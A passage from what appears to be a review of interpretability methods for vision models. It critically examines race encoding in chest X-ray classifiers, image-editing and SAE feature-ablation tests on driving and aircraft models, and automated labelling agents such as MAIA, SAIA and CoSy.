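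Keeping one region and removing the others avoids this error, as does removing larger and larger shares of the image in random order. A third option is to change the attribute in the whole image at once. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, do this with a diffusion model. They convert an X-ray into an internal code, train a second network to remove the information about race from that code, and generate new versions of the X-ray for each racial group. They then test whether a diagnostic model's prediction $\hat y$ satisfies

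$$\mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid do(A=a), Z=z] = \mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid do(A=a'), Z=z]$$

Here $A$ is race, $a$ and $a'$ are two groups, $Z$ is everything else in the image, and $do$ means that the researcher sets the value of $A$.

On CheXpert, the test flagged 96.3 percent of strongly biased models and 15.3 percent of the least biased ones. The figures for MIMIC-CXR were 95.7 and 14.7 percent. The test gives a false alarm for roughly one in seven of the least biased models, so a single positive result is not proof.

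The larger difficulty is that editing race alone assumes it is independent of everything else in the image. If hospitals X-ray one group more often with portable machines, the generator may learn to add the look of a portable X-ray when it changes the race. That look, rather than race, could then cause a change in the diagnosis.

### Image acquisition and processing

Researchers disagree about whether such differences explain race prediction. Gichoya and colleagues argue that they don't, because their networks worked at other hospitals and with data from a single hospital or type of equipment. That rules out a quirk of one hospital but not a practice that many hospitals share, such as X-raying sicker patients in bed.

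Two later findings support the idea that models predict race partly from how a scan is taken and processed. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) cite both in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. Lotter found that technical settings such as the direction of the view contribute a lot to race prediction. Burns and colleagues predicted race from a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey. This count contains no shapes or locations, so cropping out one structure can't remove the cue, though the cue could reflect either the patient's body or the machine's settings.

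*RadDiff* (2026) describes in words how sets of X-rays differ. It compares X-rays of White and Asian patients and concludes that race prediction depends largely on non-biological confounders. But listing how two sets of images differ doesn't show which differences a network uses. An edit that changed only the suspected cue would be stronger evidence.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex from heart ultrasound accurately across hospitals, while their race predictions were less accurate and transferred poorly. The race predictions seemed to rely on known confounders. This weakens any claim that race can be predicted equally well from every kind of scan, but it doesn't explain the chest X-ray results, where race predictions did transfer.

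Sutariya and Petersen tested whether removing everything outside the lungs helps. They trained networks to diagnose disease on MIMIC-CXR, froze them, and trained a new final layer to predict race. "Masking" blacks out the area outside the lungs and a margin around them, while "cropping" cuts the image to a rectangle that contains both lungs. The table gives AUCs:

| Version | Race, MIMIC-CXR | Race, CheXpert | Diagnosis, CheXpert |
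|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |

Neither edit made much difference on MIMIC-CXR, as one would expect of an attribute spread over the image. On CheXpert, cropping lowered race prediction by 0.03 and barely affected diagnosis. Most of the above-chance race prediction remained, though the researchers call cropping an effective strategy. All the race figures here are far below 0.97 because these networks were trained to detect disease rather than race, and because the researchers had removed several known sources of bias, including side views.

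### Whether diagnostic models use race

A diagnostic model can contain information about race without using it. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease and then predicted race from its frozen internal activity, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86. Gichoya and colleagues write that models appear to use race to produce different health outcomes. They didn't test this in their experiments, and they base the claim on unequal error rates that other researchers had found.

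Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) say in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it is unclear how to establish that a model uses information about a patient's race. Sutariya and Petersen report that Glocker and colleagues found diagnostic models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ordinary photographs. If so, finding race information in a diagnostic model doesn't show that it came from learning to diagnose disease.

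*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* argues that a model's encoding of demographic attributes leads to unequal performance between groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes to check for this by measuring whether unfairness rises with the strength of the encoding. Such a correlation is suggestive, but a third factor could drive both the encoding and the unfairness.

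Removing the information is a more direct test, similar to feature ablation. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this for 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and six image models whose pretraining data did not overlap with that collection. For each attribute $a$, they fitted the part of the model's vectors $X$ that a linear formula can predict from $a$, subtracted it, and retrained a simple classifier for each of ten findings:

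$$\tilde X = X - \hat X(a), \qquad \text{dependence} = \mathrm{AUC}(X) - \mathrm{AUC}(\tilde X)$$

| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Average loss in diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to read from the vectors than race, but removing it caused a loss twelve times as large. How strongly an attribute is associated with a finding in the patient records explained about half of the variation in this loss.

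The removal was incomplete, since a small neural network could still predict race from the edited vectors with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the test for five attributes with a method that also removes non-linear information, and removing race or sex again had the smallest effects. This is fairly good evidence that these classifiers rely little on race to tell patients with a finding from those without it.

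However, AUC can miss another kind of use. If a model adds the same amount to the disease score of every patient in one group, the group's internal ranking and AUC stay the same, but more of its healthy patients exceed the threshold for a diagnosis. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), none of the 299 models showed a significant racial difference in AUC, but 259 showed one in false positives on MIMIC-CXR and 140 did on CheXpert.

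The same study compared models pretrained on medical reports that state the patient's race, sex and age with models pretrained on reports without such terms. The median racial difference in false positives was 0.102 with the terms and 0.092 without them, so naming race in the reports made little difference. The shift in scores could come from race itself or from something else that differs between racial groups, such as how common or severe a disease is.

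Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, measured underdiagnosis before and after removing linear information about race, sex and age together. Underdiagnosis is the rate at which a model, at a given threshold, calls patients with disease healthy. With one image model, BiomedCLIP, the gap in this rate between Black and White patients shrank from 0.095 to 0.044, but the confidence interval for the change included zero. With another, RAD-DINO, the gap went from 0.106 to 0.096.

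The results for age were clearer. With BiomedCLIP, the gap for patients under 40 fell from 0.167 to 0.054, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction was 0.073 to 0.153. So removing demographic information can change who gets a diagnosis, even though the evidence for race is inconclusive. Askari and Golnari removed all three attributes at once, so the change may not be due to age information alone.

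### Markers that can be cut out

X-rays also carry marks that resemble the photographer's tag on horse pictures. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) shows examples of hospital tokens, small marks that can reveal where a radiograph was taken. An "L" or "R" marking the patient's left or right side is also common. *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) cites a COVID-19 classifier that used the letter as evidence of the disease.

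Banerjee and colleagues ran the patch experiment partly to test whether such markers explain race prediction. Blacking out the top right patch, where markers often appear, left an AUC of 0.91, the same as blacking out the middle of the image. The model could have used a marker elsewhere instead, but the central patch alone, where a marker is unlikely to lie, still gave 0.82. Together, the two results suggest that markers are unlikely to explain most of the race prediction.

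Text did matter for a simpler task, recognising the direction from which an X-ray was taken. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a network trained on unedited images became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the text from the test images, because it had learned to depend on that text. Networks trained on images with the text inpainted or covered with boxes did well, so the images contain enough other evidence for the task.

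Even when a mark is easy to cover, covering it may not remove the information it carries. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* describes this problem for a network that has to tell left knees from right ones. Radiographers usually place the marker for a right knee on the left side of the image and the marker for a left knee on the right, so the position of a black rectangle over the marker would still show which knee it was. The researchers cropped the training images so that neither the marker nor any trace of its removal was visible.

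## Image edits and feature ablation in driving and aircraft models

In three studies from 2026, researchers tested SAE features by changing the model's input and, separately, by changing the features inside the model. Two of the studies used driving models, and the third used a model that recognises aircraft. Features in driving models are harder to interpret because the camera image is only one of the inputs, so a feature that seems to respond to something visible may instead be tracking the car's speed or route.

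### Changing only the camera image

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a model that plans a car's path for the next five seconds. Its inputs are one front camera image, the car's motion over the past four seconds and a route instruction (straight, left or right). The model first computes a vector of 384 numbers from the motion and the route alone. Four layers then add information from the image to this vector. The model generates 50 candidate paths from the result, scores them and picks the best. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the vector after the fourth layer using 384 features, with at most 24 active at a time.

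Because the vector starts from motion and route, a feature that is active at red lights may only reflect that the car has slowed down. To measure how much the image matters, Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images through the model, each with every combination of three route instructions and two motion histories. They divided the variation in the feature activations among the inputs. The image alone accounted for 14.3 percent, the route for 26.1 percent and past motion for 24.0 percent. Another 18.5 percent came from interactions, where the effect of the image depended on the route or the motion, so only about a third of the variation involved the image.

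For the editing test, they kept past motion and route fixed and changed only the image. A language model that can read images looked at each of 1,000 scenes and proposed at most one edit, which an image-editing model then carried out. This produced 615 edited images:

| Edit | Images |
|---|---|
| Green light to red | 193 |
| Pedestrian added | 145 |
| Red light to green | 95 |
| Stop sign added | 46 |
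| Other changes to lights, signs or pedestrians | 136 |

A program checked each proposed edit against a list of ten permitted edits, but it did not check the finished image. Gagvani and colleagues average their results over "successful edits" without saying how they judged success. Their examples of failure include a clearly visible stop sign that barely shortened the planned path. If they left out such cases, the averages overstate how reliably the model reacts. In another failure, the editor added an oddly placed stop sign, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars.

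They report no control edits. For example, the same editor could have redrawn a green light as green, or added an object the size of a stop sign but irrelevant to driving, such as a shop sign.

In the study's examples, turning a green light red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop, and adding a stop sign shortened the path. A full stop is the expected response to a red light and is hard to explain as an edit artefact. The accompanying changes in feature activation are less certain, since an artefact could cause some of them. None of the permitted edits changes another vehicle, so the study provides no evidence about licence plates or other identifying attributes.

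### From the edited light to the brakes

To find out what the features do to the path, Gagvani and colleagues amplified them instead of switching them off:

$$z_j^{(\alpha)} = z_j + \alpha s_j, \qquad \alpha \in \{0,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ 2\}$$

Here $s_j$ is a scale based on how much feature $j$'s activation usually varies. Amplification shows what extra activation does to the planned path, but not whether the model depends on the feature's normal activation. The researchers say they don't infer the effect of lowering a feature from the effect of raising it.

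Gagvani and colleagues then compared the two tests for the features that responded most to red lights, added stop signs and added pedestrians. In 61 percent of cases, the sign of the feature's response to the edit matched the sign of its effect on braking. The correlation between the two was 0.172, so one accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in the other. They describe the alignment as consistently positive, but acknowledge that some features that respond to the edits don't have a clear corresponding effect on braking.

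Unedited scenes gave a higher correlation. Across 270 features, how strongly a feature was associated with braking in normal driving correlated at 0.434 with how much amplifying that feature increased braking. Edits were not obviously a better guide than unedited scenes, but this doesn't prove they are a worse one, because the two comparisons cover different sets of features.

Feature 137 had the strongest effect on braking. Amplifying it increased braking in every scene tested, by 0.7 standard deviations on average at the highest setting. Yet it belongs to a group of features that are most active in scenes of fast, straight driving, where the car brakes slightly less than average, so someone naming the feature from those scenes might expect amplification to reduce braking. The feature may encode speed, with the model planning to brake harder when the car seems to be going faster. An image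 edit can't test this because the model gets its speed from the motion history, so a better test would keep the image and change the speed.

### Driving the Wrong Way

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, studied two existing driving models, GTRS and iPad. GTRS scores each candidate path separately on progress, collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and other criteria. Motzkus and Bernhard trained an SAE with 256 features on the vector from which GTRS computes these scores.

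To label the features, the researchers grouped those that were active on the same scenes and looked at the scenes that activated each group most strongly. They also used heat maps from a variant of LRP, the method that revealed the photographer's tag on horse pictures. They warn that these heat maps can mislead, partly because GTRS's design tends to put high relevance in the centre of the image regardless of what a feature responds to.

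Motzkus and Bernhard made much coarser changes to the input than Gagvani and colleagues did. They removed a whole camera or one of the values describing the car's motion, and recorded which features changed. In iPad, removing the backward-facing camera had no effect on feature activations, which is good evidence that the model ignores this camera. But removing a camera can't show which object in its picture a feature responds to. Motzkus and Bernhard describe several features for a car ahead that differ in sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Editing the image to change only the car's colour would test whether colour matters.

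They tested the features' effect on the output by setting one feature at a time to its average activation and measuring how much each score changed. The "car ahead" features affected every score, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the model has learned to associate cars with traffic lights because cars often queue at them. This is plausible, but because of the same queues, the people naming the features could have mislabelled them, and the features may respond to junctions or to the lights themselves.

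Finally, they switched off three features that influenced several scores, one of which seemed to have a harmful effect:

| Score | All features on | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Without the SAE, the model scored 0.524 overall, so the real gain is about 0.07. Motzkus and Bernhard don't say what the three features respond to, and they don't report what happens when three other features are switched off. The altered model drove more cautiously and made less progress. Other changes that favour slower paths might also raise the overall score. Switching off many random sets of three equally active features would show how often the score rises.

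### Four blurs on aircraft photographs

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, used controls for both the image edits and the feature ablation. The model, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Tiny, sorts photographs of aircraft into 70 families, such as Boeing 747, with 92.2 percent accuracy. For each image, its last stage outputs a 7 by 7 grid of cells, with a vector of 768 numbers for each cell. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents these vectors using a dictionary of 8,192 features.

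Sharma chose eight features whose top-activating patches seemed to show a recognisable part, such as landing gear or cabin windows. For the 50 patches that activated each feature most, Sharma made four blurred versions of the image:

- **Target patch:** the cell where the feature is most active.
- **Enlarged target:** the block of 3 by 3 cells around it.
- **Random patch:** another cell of the same image, as a control.
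- **Enlarged random region:** the block of 3 by 3 cells around that random cell, also as a control.

The table gives averages over the eight features:

| | Target patch | Random patch | Enlarged target | Enlarged random region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in the feature's activation | 0.310 | 0.033 | 1.578 | 0.286 |
| Drop in the score for the correct family | 0.478 | 0.080 | 4.503 | 1.074 |
| Predictions that changed | 1.5% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 4.5% |

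Blurring the single patch has a corrected effect of 0.277 on the activation, and blurring the enlarged region has a corrected effect of 1.292, about five times as large. These features therefore depend on an area well beyond the cell where they peak. Sharma gives the original activations only on a different scale, so the share of the activation that each blur removed is unknown.

The controls aren't perfectly matched. A random cell may show only sky or runway, where a blur removes little, so blurring another detailed part of the aircraft would be a stricter control. The blocks are also cut off at the edge of the image, so a random block covers about seven cells on average, while one around a target away from the edge covers nine. But a random block can overlap the target block, which makes the control's effect larger. The difference in area is too small to explain why the activation fell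 more than five times as much with the enlarged target as with its control.

A large drop in a feature's activation did not always change many predictions. For a feature that Sharma associates with the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737, the enlarged blur lowered the activation by 1.807 but changed only 4 percent of predictions. For a feature associated with the fairings under the wing flaps, the blur lowered the activation by 1.461 and changed 54 percent of predictions.

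### Switching off the aircraft features

In the feature ablation, Sharma left the photographs unedited and set one feature to zero, either in the cell where it was most active or in all 49 cells. As controls, Sharma set a random feature to zero and measured how much the SAE's reconstruction alone changed the output.

Switching a feature off in one cell lowered the score for the correct aircraft family by 0.007 on average, and switching it off everywhere lowered it by 0.098. Switching off random features changed the score by 0.000. No prediction changed in any of these tests. The largest drop was 0.237, for a feature associated with the wings and engines of the Boeing 747.

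Switching a feature off in a single cell has a small effect partly because the model averages all 49 cells before it classifies the image. Only this averaging and the classifier come after the ablation, so later layers can do little to compensate for the missing feature. The small effect of switching a feature off in all the cells therefore suggests that each feature carries only a small part of the evidence. A blur removes everything visible in a region and changes many features at once, so the drops of 4.503 and 0.098 don't measure the same thing.

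The random-feature control is also weaker than it looks. Many of the 8,192 features may be inactive on any given photograph, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. A better control would switch off a different feature that is about equally active on the same image.

### Airline markings and registration numbers

Sharma mentions markings and liveries (airlines' paint schemes) but doesn't test whether any feature responds to them. Sharma doesn't mention registration numbers, which identify individual aircraft.

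A feature that seems to encode an aircraft type could instead encode an airline's livery if that airline flies mostly one family of aircraft. One of the eight features is labelled "fuselage windows on commercial airliners", and 78 percent of its top patches show Boeing 737s. Many airlines paint a stripe along the windows, so blurring the windows would remove the stripe too. Repainting only the stripe in the image would test its effect separately from that of the windows.

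Registration numbers matter because Sharma split the photographs at random within each family. Pictures of the same aircraft may therefore appear in both the training and the test data, and the model could recognise the aircraft by its number. Whether the number is legible depends on the aircraft's size. If a 70-metre Boeing 747 fills the width of a 224-pixel image, a letter half a metre high is less than two pixels tall. On a DH-82 biplane, about 7 metres long, the same letter is about 15 pixels tall.

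The feature associated with biplane struts is worth testing because 49 of its 50 top patches show DH-82s. As with licence plates, the edit would replace the aircraft's registration with another valid one, and the control would redraw the original letters.

### What switching off "blue feathers" adds

Blurring a blue jay's wing removes its colour, texture and markings together. Stevens and colleagues instead switched off only the "blue feathers" direction in the model's activity, and the model's answer became Clark's nutcracker.

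They give three similar examples:

| Feature switched off | Original answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Yellow feathers" | Tropical kingbird | Grey kingbird |
| Black necklace on the chest | Canada warbler | Wilson's warbler |
| "Red feathers" | Purple finch | Field sparrow |

Each time, the new answer is a similar bird that lacks the marking named in the label. This is better evidence than a drop in the score alone, because the label suggests which kind of bird should replace the original.

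However, the new answer may already have been the model's second choice. The grey kingbird is a close relative of the tropical kingbird, and Clark's nutcracker and the blue jay both belong to the crow family. Any ablation that weakened the evidence for the original species might therefore have given the same result. Recording the second choice before the ablation and switching off other features active on the same bird would help test this.

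Checking the label itself would still require an image edit. If the feature encodes blue feathers, recolouring the blue jay's feathers grey should lower the feature's activation, and colouring another species blue should raise it. If a blue car also activates the feature, "blue" would be a better label.

Stevens and colleagues also switched off a "sand" feature in a model that labels each part of a scene. They removed it from every patch, but only the labels in the sandy area changed noticeably, to "earth, ground" and "water". The feature could still be responding to the colour of sand, its texture or the presence of a beach.

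### When the two tests disagree

A feature can respond strongly to an edit even though switching it off doesn't change the output. Sharma's aircraft features come close to this. Either the model doesn't use the feature, or other features carry the same information and make up for its loss. Switching off a group of features that respond to the same edit can distinguish between these explanations. Joseph and colleagues made CLIP more resistant to misleading text by switching off 495 features together.

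The opposite can happen when the label is wrong. Take a "car ahead" feature that affects a driving model's traffic-light score, with these invented activations:

| Image | Activation |
|---|---|
| Car ahead, red light | 4.0 |
| Car removed, red light | 3.9 |
| Car ahead, light turned green | 0.5 |

The feature responds to the light and hardly at all to the car. The ablation result is still correct, because the traffic-light score depends on this feature. But anyone who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that the model mistakes cars for traffic lights, and might try to fix that.

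When a feature both responds to the edit and affects the output, it may still contribute little to the model's reaction to that edit. A combined test can measure its contribution. Let $y(I)$ be the planned braking on the original image and $y(I_{\text{edit}})$ the braking after the light turns red. Let $y_i(I_{\text{edit}})$ be the braking on the edited image when the researcher holds feature $i$ at its original activation. The share of the reaction that depends on the feature's change is

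$$\text{share}_i = \frac{y(I_{\text{edit}}) - y_i(I_{\text{edit}})}{y(I_{\text{edit}}) - y(I)}$$

If braking is 0.2 at the green light, 1.2 at the red light and 0.9 at the red light with the feature held fixed, the feature's share of the change in braking is 0.3/1.0, or 30 percent. The shares of different features need not add up to 100 percent, since several features may carry the same information. Gagvani and colleagues had the edited images and the means to change a feature, but they don't report using the two together.

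### Whether a feature returns when the SAE is retrained

All these results apply to one SAE, and another trained on the same layer may have different features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether an ablation has the same effect in an SAE trained from a different random seed.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and sampled 128 features from each SAE. An algorithm paired each feature with a partner in each of the other four, choosing the pairs so that their directions were as similar as possible overall. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. Li then switched off each feature and its partner separately and compared the resulting changes in the vision model's output on 500 new images:

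$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta_{\text{partner}} - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the output from switching off the original feature, and $\delta_{\text{partner}}$ is the change from switching off its partner. The effect counts as recurring if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, meaning the two changes differ by no more than half the size of $\delta$.

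| Model and layer | SAE features | Pairs where the effect recurred | Features whose effect recurred in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

When Li shuffled the partners, the effect never recurred in 4,608 pairs, so the matches are not accidental. How often the effect recurs may depend on dictionary size. It recurred in 70 percent of pairs with the smaller dictionary, but in 41 percent in the setting Li used to develop the test, which had 6,144 features on layer 11 of DINOv2.

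Similar directions are not enough for the effect to recur, because two features can point the same way but be active on different patches. Li measures how much the contributions of two partners differ at the layer where the SAE was trained:

$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

In this formula, $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two features' directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of their activations across all patches, and $r$ is the ratio of the overall size of the partner's activations to that of the original feature's. If the directions are identical and the activations equally large, $c$ and $r$ are both 1, and $\rho$ must still be at least 0.875 for the error to stay within 0.25. Using that limit to predict whether the effect would recur in the output gave the wrong answer for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li added this rule after seeing the main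 results, but it also did well on a second sample of features.

Li could not establish whether labels recur, because over 90 percent of the sampled features did not match any COCO object category well enough to get a label. In the few pairs where both features got a label, the labels nearly always agreed, including in 29 of 30 pairs where the ablation effect did not recur. Two features can therefore have the same label and still affect the model differently.

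These percentages come from a single study, and its SAEs differ from most of those described above. Li trained them on only 4,000 images, and they averaged between 76 and 552 active features per patch, compared with at most 24 in the driving model's SAE. The results may not carry over to SAEs trained on more images or with fewer active features.

Li also didn't edit any images, so we still don't know whether paired features respond alike to a red light or a missing licence plate. Gagvani and colleagues trained one SAE per layer, and Sharma trained only one. Repeating their edits with several SAEs trained on the same layer would show whether a feature such as the one for braking appears each time.

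## Automated agents that design the edits

In the driving study by Gagvani and colleagues, a language model proposed one edit per scene but received no measurements of how the features responded. An automated agent is a language model that receives these measurements and uses them to choose the next experiment. To test a feature, the agent might view the top-activating images, propose the label "car", and ask an image generator for cars seen from the side. If these give low activations, it could replace the licence plate in one of the top-activating images with plain bumper and, if the activation drops, revise the label to "licence plate".

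### MAIA

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, introduced MAIA, which works this way on single neurons. It uses GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, to write short Python programs. A computer runs each program and returns the resulting images and activations. The programs can call four main tools:

- A search for the 15 ImageNet validation images that activate the neuron most, with the active region marked.
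- An image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5, which draws a picture from a description.
- An image editor, InstructPix2Pix, which follows instructions such as "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt".
- A second copy of GPT-4V that describes images without knowing the history of the experiment.

The second copy isn't given the agent's current label, so the label can't bias its output. That output could also serve as a rough manipulation check, for instance by describing an edited car as still having a plate. MAIA's instructions don't require such a check or a control edit.

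MAIA's instructions are to list several hypotheses, test them all, and continue until it has proved or disproved each one, but also to update its hypotheses only when images produce higher activations than before. An edit that refutes a label often lowers the activation, so an agent that followed this last rule strictly would ignore some of its most useful results.

### Artificial neurons with known answers

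Nobody knows the correct label of a real neuron for certain, so Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons whose labels they had chosen themselves. Each uses Grounding DINO, a program that finds whatever a text prompt names. If $s_A$ is the program's confidence that it has found concept $A$, the three kinds of neuron work as follows:

| Kind | Example | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| One concept | stripes | $s_A$ |
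| Either of two | truck or train | $s_A$ or $s_B$, or their average if both are present |
| Conditional | dog, if there is a leash | $s_A$ if $B$ is present, otherwise none |

MAIA investigates these synthetic neurons with the same tools it uses on real ones. Crowdworkers then saw each neuron's true label with two descriptions and picked the description closer to the label. The descriptions came from MAIA, human experts and MILAN, an earlier program that describes top-activating images without running experiments. The crowdworkers preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73 percent of trials, MAIA's to an expert's in 53 percent, and an expert's to MILAN's in 83 percent. The experts were interpretability researchers who used MAIA's tools and labelled a quarter of the neurons.

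On these neurons, MAIA was about as good as one expert. But the judges only compared two descriptions, so the one they preferred can still be wrong. The concepts came from human annotations of real neurons, so they are things that people tend to name. They include "car", "tires" and "text", but no licence plate or individual person.

For 300 real neurons, Rott Shaham and colleagues tested how well each label predicted activations. A language model picked seven image descriptions that fitted the label and seven that didn't, and an image generator drew them. The table gives the average activation on the fitting images minus the average on the others:

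| Model | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.57 | 2.23 | 2.17 |
| CLIP | 1.05 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| DINO | 1.35 | 0.64 | 2.15 |

The DINO figure for MAIA comes from the per-layer results because the paper's printed average doesn't match them. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to choose labels and runs no experiments, yet it did slightly better than MAIA on two of the three models. Rott Shaham and colleagues emphasise the activation on images that fit the label, considered alone, and MAIA is ahead on all three models by that measure.

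A test on dog pictures gives better evidence for the value of experiments. A network had learned to tell four breeds apart partly by the backgrounds of the pictures, such as snow or jungle. MAIA examined 50 of the network's neurons and kept the 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. A classifier trained on those 22 was 83.7 percent accurate when the backgrounds changed, compared with 73.1 percent for the original network. When GPT-4V only captioned the top-activating images and the researchers kept the neurons whose captions mentioned dogs, accuracy was 69.0 percent. The comparison with captioning isn't exact, because MAIA was asked directly about backgrounds and GPT-4V wasn't.

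### An agent that checks its own conclusion

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a step that checks whether the agent's conclusion predicts the classifier's scores on new images. Their agent, SAIA, looks for attributes that raise a classifier's score for an object, such as flowers in pictures of vases. Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, another copy of the language model writes ten descriptions of the object with the attribute and ten without it, and an image generator draws all 20. If the classifier's average scores for the two groups are too close, SAIA receives the pictures and scores and starts another round.

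In one run, SAIA first concluded that a classifier scored teddy bears higher in educational settings. The highest-scoring test images showed children interacting with the bear, so SAIA narrowed its hypothesis to that interaction. Most runs end after two to four rounds, and the limit is ten.

To score SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 artificial classifiers with 18 kinds of reliance. For an image $I$, let $O(I)$ be Grounding DINO's score for the object. The classifier's output is

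$$C(I) = \begin{cases} \text{a low random score} & \text{if the object is absent} \\ O(I) & \text{if the object and the attribute are present} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(I) & \text{if only the object is present} \end{cases}$$

The paper gives no equation, and the factor $1-\alpha$ follows from its statement that a higher $\alpha$ means stronger reliance. A separate model decides whether the attribute is present. The attributes include colours, materials, settings, and the age or gender of the person with the object. Some pairings are deliberately unusual, such as an apron classifier that gives higher scores when a man is wearing the apron. A car classifier that relies on licence plates would fit this design, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

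Over successive rounds, SAIA's conclusions became better at predicting which generated images would score high. By the end, they predicted this better than MAIA's conclusions and those from the best of ten MAIA-style runs. The second comparison matters because SAIA keeps revising until it passes a test much like the final one, and the researchers used the final test to choose the best of the ten runs. For classifiers with strong reliance, GPT-4 compared descriptions with the true answer and judged SAIA's better than those of the other methods in 59 to 62 percent of pairs, a modest advantage over the 50 percent that would indicate no preference.

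### Generating images from a label

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) offers a simpler check that needs no agent. It uses the neuron's label as a prompt for an image generator and tests whether the generated images excite the neuron more than photographs of random things do. One score is the AUC, here the probability that a generated image excites the neuron more than a photograph does. The other is the difference between the neuron's average activations on the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of its activations on the photographs.

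Kopf and colleagues tested CoSy on output neurons, whose correct label is the class name. In four models, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49. CoSy can therefore detect a completely wrong label, but this experiment didn't include labels that are nearly right.

Suppose a feature responds only to licence plates and someone has labelled it "car". The generator draws 50 cars, and because cars in its training pictures usually had plates, 45 of the drawings have one. If 2 percent of the ordinary photographs also show a plate, the AUC is

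$$0.9 \times 0.98 + \tfrac12 \times 0.9 \times 0.02 \approx 0.89$$

That would pass as a good label. In Kopf and colleagues' comparison of labelling methods, even the best method averaged 0.89 on a vision transformer. Generating more pictures of cars wouldn't help, because they would show plates too. The reverse error is just as easy to make, since a picture generated from "licence plate" will often show a car.

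Editing a photograph and checking that the plate is gone is more reliable than asking the generator for a car without a plate. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion sometimes failed at this kind of request, such as one for a flagpole without a flag.

CoSy can also give a correct label a low score if the generator can't draw it. MILAN often produces labels such as "white areas", and Kopf and colleagues think such labels contributed to its low scores.

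*LINE* (2026) uses a language model and generated images to improve labels over several rounds, then scores them with CoSy. Trying more labels makes it more likely that one will be "licence plate". But the search and the score both depend on generated images, so if both generators draw plates on cars, the score won't show that "car" is the wrong label for a feature that responds to plates.

### Coverage and cost

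*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, a news item from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory that developed MAIA, contrasts MAIA with methods that label data in a single pass. Automation should let researchers test far more labels than they could by hand, but there is little evidence of this so far. MAIA's main evaluation covered 300 real neurons, while the Yonsei group labelled about 6,600 features by hand.

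Li and colleagues put the cost of a ten-round run at about $3, with each round taking 10 to 20 minutes. At two to four rounds per feature, a dictionary of 24,576 features would take roughly 8,000 to 33,000 hours on one machine and cost about $15,000 to $30,000, if the cost is proportional to the number of rounds. The work can be split across many machines. An agent still takes much longer per feature than a person who looks at a display for a minute, but it tests every label with an experiment.

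Some systems save money by leaving out the experiments. The labelling program in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses one request to a language model to describe a feature from at most five top-activating samples. It then checks the description against other samples that activate the feature and against random ones. Few random pictures will show a car without a plate, so this check can't show whether the feature encodes cars or licence plates.

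*AnyBottle* (2026) applies MAIA to SAE features, using language models that run locally. Its instructions recommend one to three generated or edited images per experiment, and the agent has to conclude after 25 rounds. With so few images per experiment, one odd picture can easily mislead the agent.

### The generator's associations

An agent can only run experiments that use images its generator can produce. Li and colleagues noticed that their generator almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". Such pictures can't show whether a tie classifier also depends on the wearer's gender.

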